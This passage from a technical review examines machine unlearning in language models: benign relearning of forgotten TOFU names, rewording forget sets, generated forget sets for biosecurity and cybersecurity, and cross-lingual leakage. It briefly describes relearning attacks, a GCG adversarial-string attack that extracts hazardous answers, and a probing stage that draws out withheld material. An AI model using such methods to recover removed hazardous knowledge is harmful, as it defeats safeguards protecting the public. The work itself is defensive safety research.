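Further training on two kinds of text might bring back Verlind's diagnosis. The first is other text about Verlind, such as an article about his bakery. The second is text about someone else that has almost the same wording as the sentence the developer unlearned, such as "In 2019 doctors at the Lindmark clinic diagnosed the carpenter Jonas Feld with asthma".

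Researchers first suspected the topic. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, prepared three texts for each of three unlearning tasks. For Harry Potter, the first text described Harry himself, the second covered wizards and magic in general, and the third was Lorem ipsum, a meaningless filler text that printers use. They trained the unlearned model on one text at a time and measured how much of the original model's wording reappeared in its answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the results for gradient ascent:

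| Task | After unlearning | Closest topic | More distant topic | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| WMDP | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Famous people | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Hu and colleagues concluded that recovery seems to depend on how closely the new text relates to the forgotten subject. The last row fits this less well than the others. Its closest text, about films and celebrities, restored nearly the same amount as the more distant text about car brands. After NPO, the car brand text restored slightly more, with 0.26 against 0.25.

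In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the comparison. The texts differed in length, and BLUR's scores came from one pass through each, so a longer text gave the model more weight updates. They repeated the experiment with the same number of updates for every text and recorded the best score reached at any point. Most of the advantage of the text on the closest topic disappeared. On Harry Potter, even the filler restored about as much as the text about Harry.

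That result doesn't show that filler brings back facts, because the score also counts ordinary words such as "the name of" and can rise when further training only repairs a damaged model's sentences. Yoon and colleagues' main experiment avoids this problem by counting only exact names.

### The names of ten authors

They took a version of Llama 2 7B that had learned all of TOFU, and unlearned everything about ten of its authors. Their target was the questions that ask for an author's full name. One of these gives a birthplace, Kuwait City, and a date in 1956, and the right answer is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. They then trained the unlearned model on one of two sets:

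- The topic set has the other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born.
- The wording set asks for the full names of different authors, such as one born in Taipei, whom the model was meant to remember all along.

To check that the sets differ as intended, they calculated a similarity score for pairs of sentences:

$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

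Here d is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sentence into the other, and |s| is a sentence's length in characters. The score depends on spelling, not on meaning. For example, "born in Oslo" and "born in Rome" score 0.67 because four of twelve characters differ, while "born in Oslo" and "a native of Oslo" score only 0.38.

The wording set had an average similarity of 0.4513 to the target questions, and the topic set 0.2349. By this measure, the topic set barely resembled the target, since even Lorem ipsum scored 0.18 against the Harry Potter material. The wording set was also much closer to the target on two other measures, both based on grammatical structure.

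Further training on the wording set brought the names back, but training on the topic set hardly did. In one comparison, the model gave 80 per cent of the names after 23 steps on the wording set and none after 47 steps on the topic set. The results were similar for gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. SCRUB alternates between matching the original model on the retain set and moving away from it on the forget set. It suppressed the names soonest, but training on the wording set restored them completely.

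Yoon and colleagues also put a retrained reference model through the same training. It never produced a name with either set, so the names the unlearned model produced must have come from its weights. However, the success rates change in steps of 10 points, which suggests there were only about ten target questions.

The topic set's failure is striking because its text contains the names. But the comparison may be slightly unfair, because the topic set's questions give the name and ask for a fact, whereas the target questions give facts and ask for the name. Training in one direction may do little for the other, and the experiment has no set that describes the ten authors first and names them last in unfamiliar wording.

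Yoon and colleagues' gradient comparison is consistent with this result. They compared the average weight update that each set would cause in the unlearned model with the update from training on the target questions. The wording set's update was much closer in direction to the target questions' update than the topic set's was, so each training step on other authors' names also moved the model part of the way back to the forgotten names.

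### The stock phrase and the name

The forget-set answer about Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti shows what the model had lost. It begins "The full name of the fictitious author born in Kuwait City", repeats the date of birth, and only then gives the name, so about nineteen words are stock phrasing and three are information. Many other answers begin almost the same way.

Gradient ascent doesn't distinguish the name from the rest of the answer. The names differ, but the same stock opening recurs across answers, so the updates against it add up. Making that opening improbable is also enough to hide the name, because the model no longer begins the sentence that ends with it.

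Yoon and colleagues measured this with a ratio:

$$\text{loss ratio} = \frac{L_{\text{template}}}{L_{\text{keyword}}}$$

The ratio is the average prediction error on the stock words divided by the average error on the name. If the errors were 10 and 2, the ratio would be 5, and unlearning would have affected mostly the phrasing. The ratio rose steadily during unlearning. Training on other authors' names then made the stock phrase likely again, and the forgotten names reappeared with it.

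A high ratio alone doesn't prove that the name survived, since both errors could be large. In a second, more convincing test, Yoon and colleagues gave the unlearned model the opening of the answer, up to the word "is", and let it continue. It completed about 90 per cent of the names correctly, so the model had mostly lost the nineteen words before the name but kept the three-word name itself.

Training a model to refuse gave even weaker protection. Models trained to answer "I don't know", or to prefer a refusal through DPO, stopped giving the names sooner than models trained with gradient ascent or NPO, but they recovered nearly all the names within a few steps of training on the wording set. A refusal is a stock phrase, so further training on questions with proper answers probably removes it quickly.

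### Rewording the questions

If unlearning suppresses a phrase because it keeps recurring, varying the phrase should shift the suppression towards the name. Yoon and colleagues vary the wording with a method they call syntactic diversification. They had GPT-4o rewrite the questions that ask for names, each in a different style. The question about Kuwait City became a statement that someone born there on a certain day later became a known author, followed by a request to identify the person. The researchers discarded rewordings that changed the meaning or were too similar to one another.

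The rewording changed only the questions, so the answer about Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti still began with its nineteen stock words. But the rewording lowered the questions' average similarity to those in the wording set from 0.4513 to 0.2241.

With gradient ascent on the reworded questions, the loss ratio settled near 1, meaning that the name and the stock phrase became similarly improbable. When Yoon and colleagues again supplied the opening of the answer, the model completed 30 per cent of the names after 25 unlearning steps and none at later points. After 50 unlearning steps, training on the wording set did not bring back any names, whatever amount they tried. When unlearning used the original questions, this training still brought back 60 to 70 per cent of the names after 50 unlearning steps.

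The rewordings also reduced the damage to other knowledge. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the model needing fewer steps to forget the names.

| Average score | Original questions | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| Retain set | 0.1607 | 0.3128 |
| Real authors | 0.4014 | 0.4852 |
| World facts | 0.6056 | 0.6104 |

The retain-set score nearly doubled, but both models performed poorly. The probability of the right answer, one of three measures averaged in the score, rose only from 0.4 to 6 per cent. In practice, a developer would add a retain loss to prevent this much damage, and that might shrink the difference between the two question sets.

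The benefit is also much larger than the small gains Wu and colleagues found for gradient ascent, but questions that ask for full names in nearly identical words are unusually well suited to rewording. Wu and colleagues didn't train their models further after unlearning, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

### Would it work outside this test?

The experiment's main weakness is that the further training matched the old questions but not the new ones. The reworded questions are about as unlike the wording set (0.2241) as the topic set is unlike the original target (0.2349), and the topic set had brought back almost nothing to begin with. If similar wording revives forgotten names, the wording set was no longer a strong test once the questions had changed. A fairer test would train the model on other authors' names with questions in GPT-4o's new styles.

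Two results suggest that such a test wouldn't undo the whole benefit. The answers in the wording set still resembled those in the forget set, so further training could have revived the stock phrase, but the names did not return. Without any further training, the model also failed to complete the names when given the opening.

Models trained for the same number of steps don't necessarily forget the same amount. The model with reworded questions lost the names sooner, so by step 50 it had trained for more steps after losing them than the other model had. It also kept more of its other knowledge, so it can't simply have suffered more damage, but the comparison would be easier to interpret if both models had forgotten the same amount.

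The effect of wording itself held in several variations of the TOFU experiments. Yoon and colleagues found it in Phi-1.5, and in Llama when they updated all of the model's weights rather than training only a small set of added ones, as they did in their main runs. Their experiments on real knowledge are harder to interpret.

The Harry Potter experiment used Llama 2 7B, which had learned about the books in pretraining, and ten similarly phrased trivia questions, such as when Harry's birthday is. After unlearning, training on questions about other stories, such as the date of Frodo Baggins's birthday, restored good answers. Training on paragraphs about Harry and his friends had little effect, although the paragraphs fully or partly answered five of the ten questions. However, GPT-4o graded how well each reply answered its question, and some grades ended up higher than before unlearning, probably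 because the trivia training had taught the model to answer trivia questions better. Without a retrained reference, it is unclear how much of the gain came from that.

On WMDP, the target was a few paragraphs from a review article about ACE, an enzyme that helps regulate blood pressure. Yoon and colleagues made one training text by replacing key terms in the article's sentences with nonsense, so that a family of enzymes became a family of "stalactites". A second text copied the form of the test questions but had unrelated content. Training on the first text restored nearly all the answers after about 24 steps, while training on the second restored much less. They conclude that resemblance to the unlearned text matters more than resemblance to the test. Similarly, Feng and colleagues found that models tended to need fewer examples to relearn when the new data had the same format as the unlearning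 data.

But the nonsense text still names ACE and its two human forms, while the second text never mentions them. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of topic from the effect of wording.

A model can relearn forgotten facts even when the retraining text is worded differently from the unlearning text. Deeb and Roger used plain statements for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining, and most of the pretrained facts still came back.

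None of the experiments on real knowledge tested the reworded questions as a remedy. WMDP's scientific prose has fewer stock phrases to break up, and Wang and colleagues' study of noisy forget sets found that rewriting it made almost no difference to unlearning. Rewording should help most with records that follow a template, such as a clinic's letters or a customer database. Relearning is also hardest to prevent by other means in these cases, because a company that lets customers train its model can reject data about Verlind but has little reason to reject letters about other patients.

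In a later position paper, *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue that researchers should reserve the word "unlearning" for making a model indistinguishable from a retrained reference. They recommend checking for leftover influence with paraphrases, harmless further training and quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely. Unlearning with the reworded TOFU questions has passed one version of the further-training check.

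### Changing the method instead

Other researchers have tried to prevent relearning by changing the training method rather than the forget set. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) took a small model that knew English and Korean and trained it until its output closely matched that of a model that had only seen English. When they then trained both on Korean, the first model learned it much faster, so even a near-perfect match with a retrained reference's output doesn't guarantee removal. A new model with random weights, trained to imitate an unlearned one, relearned far more slowly. UNDO, their version that needs less computing, partly scrambles the unlearned model's weights and then trains it to recover its earlier output. At its strongest, UNDO was as robust as retraining and used 60 to 80 per cent of the computing, but only in experiments with small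 models. On WMDP, it lowered Gemma 2 2B's general knowledge score by 4.88 per cent, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) makes a less drastic change by adding a training term that targets minor components of the model's activations. Adding this term to RMU reduced how much the model relearned on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions and on the years of historical events. Rewording questions takes far less computing than UNDO, and Llama 3 8B's rewordings protected the TOFU names nearly as well as GPT-4o's. But rewording leaves the model's old weights largely in place, and Lee and colleagues' experiment with Korean shows how much knowledge those weights can retain even when the output doesn't reveal it. A developer could also unlearn with reworded questions first and then apply UNDO.

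## Can a language model write the forget set for a whole subject?

Rewording works when a developer can write down the statement to remove, which isn't possible for a whole subject such as biosecurity. Language models can write text about a subject cheaply, and the generated text sometimes works as well as an expert collection. But the outcome depends heavily on the unlearning method. Two groups that tested generated textbooks on the same model, Llama 3 8B, got quite different results.

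### Why a subject has no complete forget set

Even one song's lyrics are hard to trace through training data. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, searched for the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" in a text collection used to train the OLMo models. Exact five-word matches covered 94 per cent of the song and came from at least 147 documents. Besides lyrics sites, the words appeared in sources such as a Python file, a newspaper report about a flash mob, and a food review that worked the chorus into a description of a sandwich.

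Seven-word matches in the same collection also covered about a fifth of a song released after the collection was made, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. A forget set for that song would have to include the poem, or the model could still recite part of the lyrics.

Biosecurity has no official text to search for, as a song does, and an exact search for one paper's wording would miss another paper that describes the same technique in different words. The subject also has no clear boundary, since a paper on how viruses spread may be both ordinary medical research and useful background for an attacker. Li and colleagues dealt with this by sorting knowledge into three levels: general science that models should keep, the specialised knowledge that WMDP tests, and details too dangerous to publish.

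Their biosecurity forget set includes the papers from which the experts wrote the test questions. For the cybersecurity set, the researchers searched GitHub for a list of terms and had a language model, Mixtral, rate each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed technical content about attacks. They kept only passages rated 9 or higher, so a language model already did much of the selecting for this "expert" set. The Center for AI Safety's download page, *WMDP Benchmark*, lists about 24,500 texts for biosecurity and 1,000 for cybersecurity.

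Zhu and colleagues write that an expert forget set may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but they base this on the cost of WMDP's test questions. The forget sets still took expert time to define the threats, choose the topics and find suitable sources, and most of that work would have to be repeated for each new subject.

### A textbook from one keyword

Zhu and colleagues' pipeline, built around the small commercial model GPT-4o-mini, turns a subject's name into a forget set in four steps:

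1. Name 10 subdomains of the subject.
2. For each subdomain, list 20 points that a textbook should cover, separately for elementary school pupils, high school students, undergraduates and PhD students. This gives 800 points.
3. Write 5 chapters about each point, for a total of 4,000.
4. Split the chapters into sentences and keep the 20,000 longest.

Each printed sample is several sentences long, so the pieces are probably short passages. The samples are also surprisingly mild. One biosecurity sample recommends consulting local communities and indigenous peoples, and another describes how people in different cultures look after their health, such as by drinking tea in Asia.

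The researchers tested the textbooks on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods, using encyclopedia articles as the retain set. RMU turns the model's activations towards a random direction, while representation rerouting (RR) turns them away from their original direction. The third method, erasure of language memory (ELM), trains the model to write about the subject as someone without expertise would.

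They summarised each result in a single utility score:

$$U = -0.5\,S_f + 0.5\,S_r$$

$S_f$ is the percentage change in accuracy on questions about the target subject. $S_r$ is the average percentage change across three general tests, which are a mathematics test, a trivia test and MMLU, a test of broad knowledge. For example, RMU with the expert biosecurity set lowered Mistral's accuracy on WMDP biosecurity questions from 0.675 to 0.309, a change of −54.2 per cent. Its scores on the general tests fell by 5.2 per cent on average. The utility is therefore 0.5 × 54.2 − 0.5 × 5.2 = 24.5.

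Utility scores for different subjects aren't comparable. A model that guesses gets about a quarter of the questions right, so Mistral's utility in biosecurity can hardly exceed 31 unless its general scores rise. In cybersecurity, where its accuracy started at 0.415, the limit is about 20.

For each combination of model, method and forget set, Zhu and colleagues tried a range of settings and averaged the scores from the three with the highest utility. They chose these settings partly by how well they did on the test questions, so the scores are close to the best each forget set can do. A developer without such a test would probably get worse results.

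### Textbooks against expert collections

The textbooks were compared with two forget sets that were easier to produce. One was a list of 20,000 key facts that GPT-4o-mini wrote without chapters or reader levels. The other was a set of existing documents that passed a relevance filter. The table gives average utility over the six combinations of model and method.

| Forget set | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity |
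|---|---|---|
| Expert collection | 22.5 | 15.0 |
| Generated textbooks | 17.8 | 17.3 |
| Generated key facts | 8.7 | 14.1 |
| Filtered documents | 14.5 | 7.4 |

In biosecurity, the expert set beat the textbooks in five of the six combinations. The gap was largest for Llama with RMU, where the expert set lowered accuracy to 28 per cent and the textbooks lowered it only to 49 per cent. The expert set contains the papers behind the test questions, an advantage that a real forget set might lack.

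The textbooks' lead in cybersecurity comes from a single combination. When Zhu and colleagues used RR with the expert set on Mistral, the model's mathematics score fell from 50 to 4 per cent, and the utility was only 2. Without this case, the expert set averages 17.6 and the textbooks 16.8, and the expert set did better in four of the six combinations. It is fairer to call the two about equal, which is still a good result for text generated from one keyword.

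A forget set made from real documents can still work poorly. Zhu and colleagues also tried a cybersecurity set that other researchers had built from write-ups of hacking competitions. Its average utility was about 4, mainly because unlearning with it damaged the models' general abilities.

The comparison with filtered documents is less informative than it looks, because the filter keywords were much broader than the subjects the models were supposed to forget. The filter used "Biology" for the biosecurity set and "Computer Science" for the cybersecurity set. The poor scores may reflect these keywords more than filtering itself.

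For Harry Potter, Zhu and colleagues compared textbooks about the wizarding world with excerpts from the novels. The textbooks scored higher in all six combinations, averaging 28.1 against 15.9, but some of the published figures are inconsistent. In two combinations, the two forget sets have identical scores on every test but different utilities. In a third, the utility for the novels includes a general loss of 38 per cent that doesn't appear in the individual scores. In the three combinations with consistent figures, the textbooks led by 4, 15 and 23 points.

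The test probably favoured the textbooks because it uses multiple-choice questions about the books, and a chapter explaining who the characters are resembles those questions more than a page of narrative does. Much of a novel is also ordinary English, so unlearning on excerpts may suppress language that the model uses in other tasks. With RMU, the excerpts lowered Llama's mathematics score from 75 to 21 per cent, while the textbooks lowered it only to 73.

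### Does a more varied textbook work better?

The subdomains, points and reader levels are meant to make the text more varied. To test this, Zhu and colleagues removed them one after another and measured variety with Self-BLEU. This score reflects how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in the other texts of the set, so a lower score means more variety.

| Version of the textbooks | Biosecurity: Self-BLEU | Biosecurity: utility | Cybersecurity: Self-BLEU | Cybersecurity: utility |
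|---|---|---|---|---|
| All steps | 0.758 | 17.8 | 0.811 | 17.3 |
| No points | 0.880 | 13.5 | 0.880 | 17.4 |
| No points or reader levels | 0.899 | 12.7 | 0.903 | 17.8 |
| Chapters from the keyword alone | 0.930 | 14.2 | 0.930 | 16.9 |

Each step made the text more varied. The full version had the highest average utility in biosecurity and for Harry Potter, where it scored 28.1, compared with 21.7 for chapters generated from the keyword alone. In cybersecurity, variety made no clear difference.

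In biosecurity, the full version did better than the simplest one on average, but not with every method. It won on both models with RR and ELM but scored lower on both with RMU, by 22.4 to 26.8 on Mistral and 15.5 to 20.3 on Llama. About three quarters of its overall advantage comes from RR on Llama, where it scored 21.4 against 5.0. The two intermediate versions did slightly worse on average than the simplest one, although their text was more varied.

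This may be partly because the methods use different amounts of text. At Zhu and colleagues' settings, RMU trained for at most 100 steps with four texts per step, so it used no more than 400 of the 20,000 passages, while ELM trained on 6,400. A short RMU run can benefit little from variety across 800 points and may gain more from passages that are all close to the centre of the subject. This would also explain why an expert cybersecurity set of only 1,000 texts worked so well with RMU.

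### Which model should write it?

A developer may not want to depend on a commercial model, or may find that it refuses to write about a hazardous subject. Zhu and colleagues therefore had Mistral and Llama write textbooks too, and unlearned each model with RR on its own text and on the other's. These are the utilities for biosecurity:

| Writer of the textbooks | Mistral unlearned | Llama unlearned |
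|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.5 | 21.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 29.0 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| For comparison: expert collection | 29.4 | 26.3 |

The textbooks Mistral wrote worked almost as well on Mistral as the expert collection did. The textbooks Llama wrote were the worst choice for Llama, behind Mistral's. The quality of the writer seems to have mattered more than whether it was also the model undergoing unlearning. For Harry Potter, the writer made hardly any difference, and all six scores were between 32 and 34.

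Xu and colleagues nevertheless argue that a model should write its own forget set, and their system BiForget works this way. Their reasoning is that a model learned about the subject from its own training data, so its text should resemble that data more closely than another model's text does. They put this in terms of the weight updates that unlearning would cause:

$$\|g(q) - g_f\| \le L\,W(q, p_f)$$

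Here $g_f$ is the average gradient for the real training texts about the subject, and $g(q)$ is the average gradient for generated texts. $W$ measures how far the distribution of generated texts, $q$, is from the distribution of real ones, $p_f$. The constant $L$ limits how quickly the gradient can change from one text to a similar one. Xu and colleagues assume that $W$ is smaller when the model writes its own text, and conclude that $g(q)$ must then be closer to $g_f$.

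This conclusion doesn't follow, because the inequality only sets an upper limit on the error. If the limit is 5 for the model's own text and 8 for another model's, the actual errors could still be 4 and 2. The assumption about $W$ is also what needs testing, and Llama's poor results with its own textbooks count against relying on it.

Xu and colleagues' own comparison of writers covers only Harry Potter. They measured how close each writer's text was to the subject. The model undergoing unlearning wrote the closest text, with a distance of 14.9, followed by Llama 3 8B at 18.0 and Qwen2.5 14B at 19.7. The gap between the first two is only slightly larger than the measure's standard deviation across repeated runs, which was 2.8. The model undergoing unlearning had also received extra training on the novels, so it should know them unusually well. The comparison measures the quality of the texts,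 not how well each set works for unlearning.

### How BiForget collects what a model knows

For a whole subject, BiForget builds the forget set in these steps:

1. Ask the model for central concepts, facts or characters, such as "the Elder Wand" for Harry Potter. These are the seeds.
2. Insert each seed into prepared prompts, for example one that asks what the seed means for the subject and wants two or three sentences in reply. GPT-5 wrote these prompts once in advance, so the system isn't entirely free of outside help. The model answers with different amounts of randomness.
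3. Discard answers that a filter classifies as belonging to another subject.
4. Stop when new answers no longer change the variety of the set.
5. Add a limited number of texts from a probing stage, which tries to bring out memorised or withheld material that ordinary questions miss.

To decide when to stop, BiForget converts every text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then calculates the average distance between all pairs among the n texts:

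$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1 - \cos(h_i, h_j)\bigr)$$

Here $h_i$ is the embedding of text i, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Generation stops once D changes by less than 0.001 from one check to the next.

D can become steady even when the set doesn't cover the subject. If a model wrote about only three diseases, the average distance between its texts would soon settle, and the system would stop without producing any text about a fourth. The rule saves time by detecting when more answers of the same kind add little, but coverage depends on the seeds, which depend on what the model lists when prompted.

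Writing the Harry Potter set took about five hours on one high-end graphics processor. To test the probing stage, Xu and colleagues left it out and unlearned the novels with gradient ascent. The detection score, for which zero is best, was −24.5 without probing and −15.1 with it. Probing improved the score, but gradient ascent also reduced the model's retained knowledge to zero, so neither version was usable.

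### More varied text and better forgetting

Xu and colleagues compared BiForget's text with the sets that Zhu and colleagues had used. Their diversity score is based on distances between embeddings and so reflects differences in meaning, while Self-BLEU mostly reflects repeated wording. For relevance, they averaged the embeddings of the texts closest to the subject's name and measured how far this average was from the name on a two-dimensional map. These are the figures for biosecurity:

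| Forget set | Distance from the subject's name | Diversity | Number of 128-token chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert collection | 44.4 | 0.14 | 24,453 |
| Generated textbooks | 29.7 | 0.15 | 20,505 |
| Generated key facts | 44.1 | 0.18 | 20,000 |
| Filtered documents | 37.0 | 0.34 | 26,105 |
| BiForget | 19.9 | 0.36 | 9,196 |

BiForget came first on both measures with less than half as much text. The researchers then unlearned Llama 3 8B with each set, using RMU, ELM and their own earlier method, OBLIVIATE. The next table gives the percentage of WMDP questions the model answered correctly afterwards. Before unlearning, it answered 71 per cent correctly in biosecurity and 47 per cent in cybersecurity. Guessing would give about 25 per cent.

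| Forget set | Biosecurity: RMU | Biosecurity: ELM | Biosecurity: OBLIVIATE | Cybersecurity: RMU | Cybersecurity: ELM | Cybersecurity: OBLIVIATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert collection | 28.4 | 32.2 | 32.1 | 26.3 | 27.1 | 25.7 |
| Generated textbooks | 33.0 | 60.2 | 59.2 | 27.2 | 45.3 | 28.0 |
| Generated key facts | 70.4 | 65.5 | 62.5 | 38.2 | 46.3 | 30.6 |
| Filtered documents | 55.8 | 68.8 | 61.6 | 46.9 | 46.3 | 31.6 |
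| BiForget | 26.5 | 29.3 | 24.4 | 28.6 | 33.9 | 26.5 |

In biosecurity, BiForget removed slightly more than the expert collection with every method. The textbooks came close only with RMU. With ELM, the model still answered 60.2 per cent of the questions correctly after unlearning on the textbooks, compared with 29.3 per cent after unlearning on BiForget's text. But unlearning on BiForget's text with ELM also lowered the model's general ability. Its MMLU score fell from 64 to 57, compared with a fall to 62 with the expert collection.

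The two tables suggest that neither quality measure predicts how well a forget set works. The expert collection had the lowest diversity and the greatest distance from the subject's name, yet it was the only set that came near BiForget with all three methods. The filtered documents were almost as diverse as BiForget's text, but unlearning with them removed very little. The relevance measure can mislead because a research paper can be highly relevant to biosecurity without using the word, and a text that repeats the word may contain little that the benchmark tests. It also leaves out most of each set, because it counts only the texts closest to the subject's name.

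In cybersecurity, BiForget did worse than the expert collection with all three methods, and slightly worse than the textbooks with RMU. Xu and colleagues think this is because Llama knows too little about the subject to write good text about it. That explanation fits their results but limits their argument for using a model's own text, since a model could know enough to be dangerous without being able to write a good survey of what it knows.

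The form of the text may also matter. According to Li and colleagues, almost half of WMDP's cybersecurity questions ask the model to interpret program code or network data. The expert set comes from GitHub, while the examples printed in the BiForget paper are short explanations in plain prose. In both papers' cybersecurity experiments, ELM also worked better on Llama with the expert set than with the textbooks.

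For Harry Potter, how much the model forgot depended little on whether the forget set was the novels, the textbooks or BiForget's text. Gradient ascent and NPO without a retain loss erased nearly everything with all three sets. When Xu and colleagues added a retain loss to NPO, the model answered between 12 and 13 per cent of the questions about the novels with each set, compared with 29 per cent for the retrained reference. BiForget's advantage there was that the model kept more of what it was not meant to forget.

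### Why the two papers disagree

The results conflict most clearly for ELM on Llama 3 8B in biosecurity. Zhu and colleagues lowered accuracy to 45 per cent with the textbooks and only to 57 per cent with the expert collection. Xu and colleagues found the reverse, with accuracy at 60 per cent for the textbooks and 32 per cent for the expert collection.

Part of the difference is in how hard each group pushed the model, as the general knowledge scores show:

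| Llama 3 8B, biosecurity | Accuracy in Zhu and colleagues | MMLU in Zhu and colleagues | Accuracy in Xu and colleagues | MMLU in Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks, RMU | 49 | 60 | 33 | 45 |
| Textbooks, ELM | 45 | 51 | 60 | 60 |
| Expert collection, RMU | 28 | 60 | 28 | 59 |
| Expert collection, ELM | 57 | 61 | 32 | 62 |

For the textbooks, each group got more forgetting where it also accepted more general damage. The results could reflect the same trade-off between forgetting and damage, with one group choosing a stronger setting for RMU and the other for ELM. Both papers list the same ranges for both methods' main settings, but those ranges are wide. Comparing the methods at equal MMLU scores would be more informative than comparing single results.

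This doesn't explain the expert collection's results with ELM. Xu and colleagues got much more forgetting from it at almost the same MMLU score. If both groups had used the same data and searched the same settings, Zhu and colleagues should have found this result, because it would have given them a far higher utility. Something else must have differed, perhaps how they cut and sampled the papers or how long they trained.

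Jha and colleagues found that a forget set's performance can depend heavily on the unlearning method. They searched for training text related to songs and books in three ways, then used the results as forget sets for the same models with three unlearning methods. The sets from one search reduced verbatim reproduction by 10.5 per cent with SimNPO, 32.8 per cent with RMU and 98.2 per cent with UNDIAL, which trains a model to imitate a version of its own output in which the target words are less likely. But UNDIAL also suppressed most of the works the models should have kept.

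The ranking of the three searches also changed with the unlearning method. The search just mentioned gave the strongest suppression with SimNPO and UNDIAL, but the weakest with RMU. These experiments concern the exact words of songs and books, and the sets differed in size, so they don't directly settle the dispute about biosecurity. But they make it unlikely that any one forget set is always best for a subject, so a developer would have to test the set together with the method and the model.

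### Attacks, rewordings and further training

Both papers measured the removal of hazardous knowledge mainly with WMDP's multiple-choice questions. Xu and colleagues also attacked the unlearned models with an enhanced version of GCG, a program that searches for character strings that make a model answer a question. Models unlearned on BiForget's text gave fewer correct answers under attack than models unlearned on the other sets. In one printed example about a virus, the other four models answered correctly under attack, while the BiForget model chose a wrong option.

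Neither paper tested reworded or translated WMDP questions, or related questions that need another step of reasoning. Textbook chapters and answers about many seeds might well help with these, as varied documents did in Slocum and colleagues' editing experiments.

Neither group trained its unlearned models further to see whether the knowledge returned. In an early version of their work, Li and colleagues tried this on a model that had unlearned with the expert cybersecurity set, and further training restored its score. Unlearning with generated text might withstand further training better or worse than that.

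### The generated text is sensitive too

A good forget set for a hazardous subject is an organised collection of hazardous knowledge. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gives researchers access to the expert biosecurity papers only on request, even though the papers are published research. Applicants must name their institutions and collaborators and agree not to pass the papers on without permission.

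Zhu and colleagues released their textbooks publicly. The printed passages seem harmless, and a commercial model probably leaves out the most dangerous details when it writes a school textbook. Those omissions may not weaken unlearning much. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biosecurity questions that they considered too sensitive to publish, and after unlearning, models did about as badly on these as on the public ones. But that test used the expert collection as the forget set, so we don't yet know whether mild textbooks would lower scores on the withheld questions as much.

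BiForget's text may need more protection because its probing stage is designed to draw out material that the model would normally withhold. If the probing works, the resulting file contains what an attacker would otherwise have to extract from the model piece by piece. Unlearning doesn't make that file safer, so a developer should restrict access to it from the start and delete it when the work is finished.

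## Does removal reach other languages and related facts?

A fact removed in one language can often still be retrieved in others, and the model often keeps related facts from which someone could infer it. Adding examples helps with both problems. In one set of experiments, models that had unlearned facts only in English still fully disclosed them in 55 per cent of answers across six languages, compared with 20 per cent after unlearning in the best three languages. Adding related facts to the forget set makes a removed fact harder to infer, but it can also erase much that the model should keep.

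### One fact in 174 languages and scripts

Suppose a developer unlearns Tomas Verlind's diagnosis with English examples, and someone then asks about it in Russian. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of mismatch for 174 combinations of language and script. They translated TOFU and trained three small models on it (Tiny Aya, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B), one language at a time, covering 27 languages per model. They then unlearned 20 of TOFU's invented authors in the training language and asked about them in the other languages.

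They measured what was left, the residual access, against a retrained reference:

$$R = \frac{p_U - p_O}{p_{FT} - p_O}$$

Here p is the length-adjusted probability of the right answer in the unlearned model (U), the reference (O) and the model before unlearning (FT). If these were 0.3, 0.1 and 0.9, R would be 0.25, meaning that a quarter of the original gap would remain. All figures in the table are percentages.

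| Method | Removed, same language | Removed, question translated | Removed, question and answer translated | Other languages with at least 90% removed | Left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 100.2 | 91.1 | 63.5 | 18.0 | 75.4 |
| SimNPO | 97.2 | 91.0 | 81.8 | 30.0 | 49.2 |
| Gradient difference | 99.7 | 96.4 | 110.5 | 71.1 | 26.2 |

Translating only the question seldom brought the answer back, probably because the model still had to produce the same words that unlearning had suppressed. When the answer was in another language too, RMU and SimNPO removed it much less reliably. Removal carried over most with gradient difference, but its figure of 110.5 per cent means that the right answer became less probable than in a model that had never read about the authors, so part of this effect is excessive suppression.

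Much of this leftover knowledge was weak to begin with. Finetuning had raised the right answer's probability by 0.82 on average in the training language, but by only 0.09 when both question and answer were in another language. Some gains were larger, such as about 0.3 for Danish in Tiny Aya and 0.27 for Spanish in Qwen. Developers also can't assume that only rare languages cause trouble, because after RMU the most knowledge remained in Russian in 27 of 70 models and in English in 10.

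### Scripts and sentence structure

A fact unlearned in one script can remain accessible in another. People write Hindi in its own Devanagari script or in Roman letters. Skow and colleagues unlearned facts using questions in Roman script and answers in Devanagari. When they asked in Roman script which genre an invented author mainly writes in, the probability of the right answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. When they asked the same question in Devanagari, it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. Only the question's script differed, so the suppression must have depended on it.

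Across 16 runs with two models, SimNPO and RMU both suppressed answers far more when the test questions used the same script as the unlearning questions. For SimNPO, the difference in prediction error was 6.05, which corresponds to an answer probability about 400 times lower.

To compare changes within English, the study had GPT-5.4 reword TOFU's questions using 25 paraphrase types, one of which leaves the wording unchanged. Nine types had enough questions in common to rank. The table shows how often each of six types gave the right answer a higher probability than a competing type did, before and after SimNPO. Its examples are invented variations on "Which illness did doctors find in Verlind?"

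| Change | Example | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
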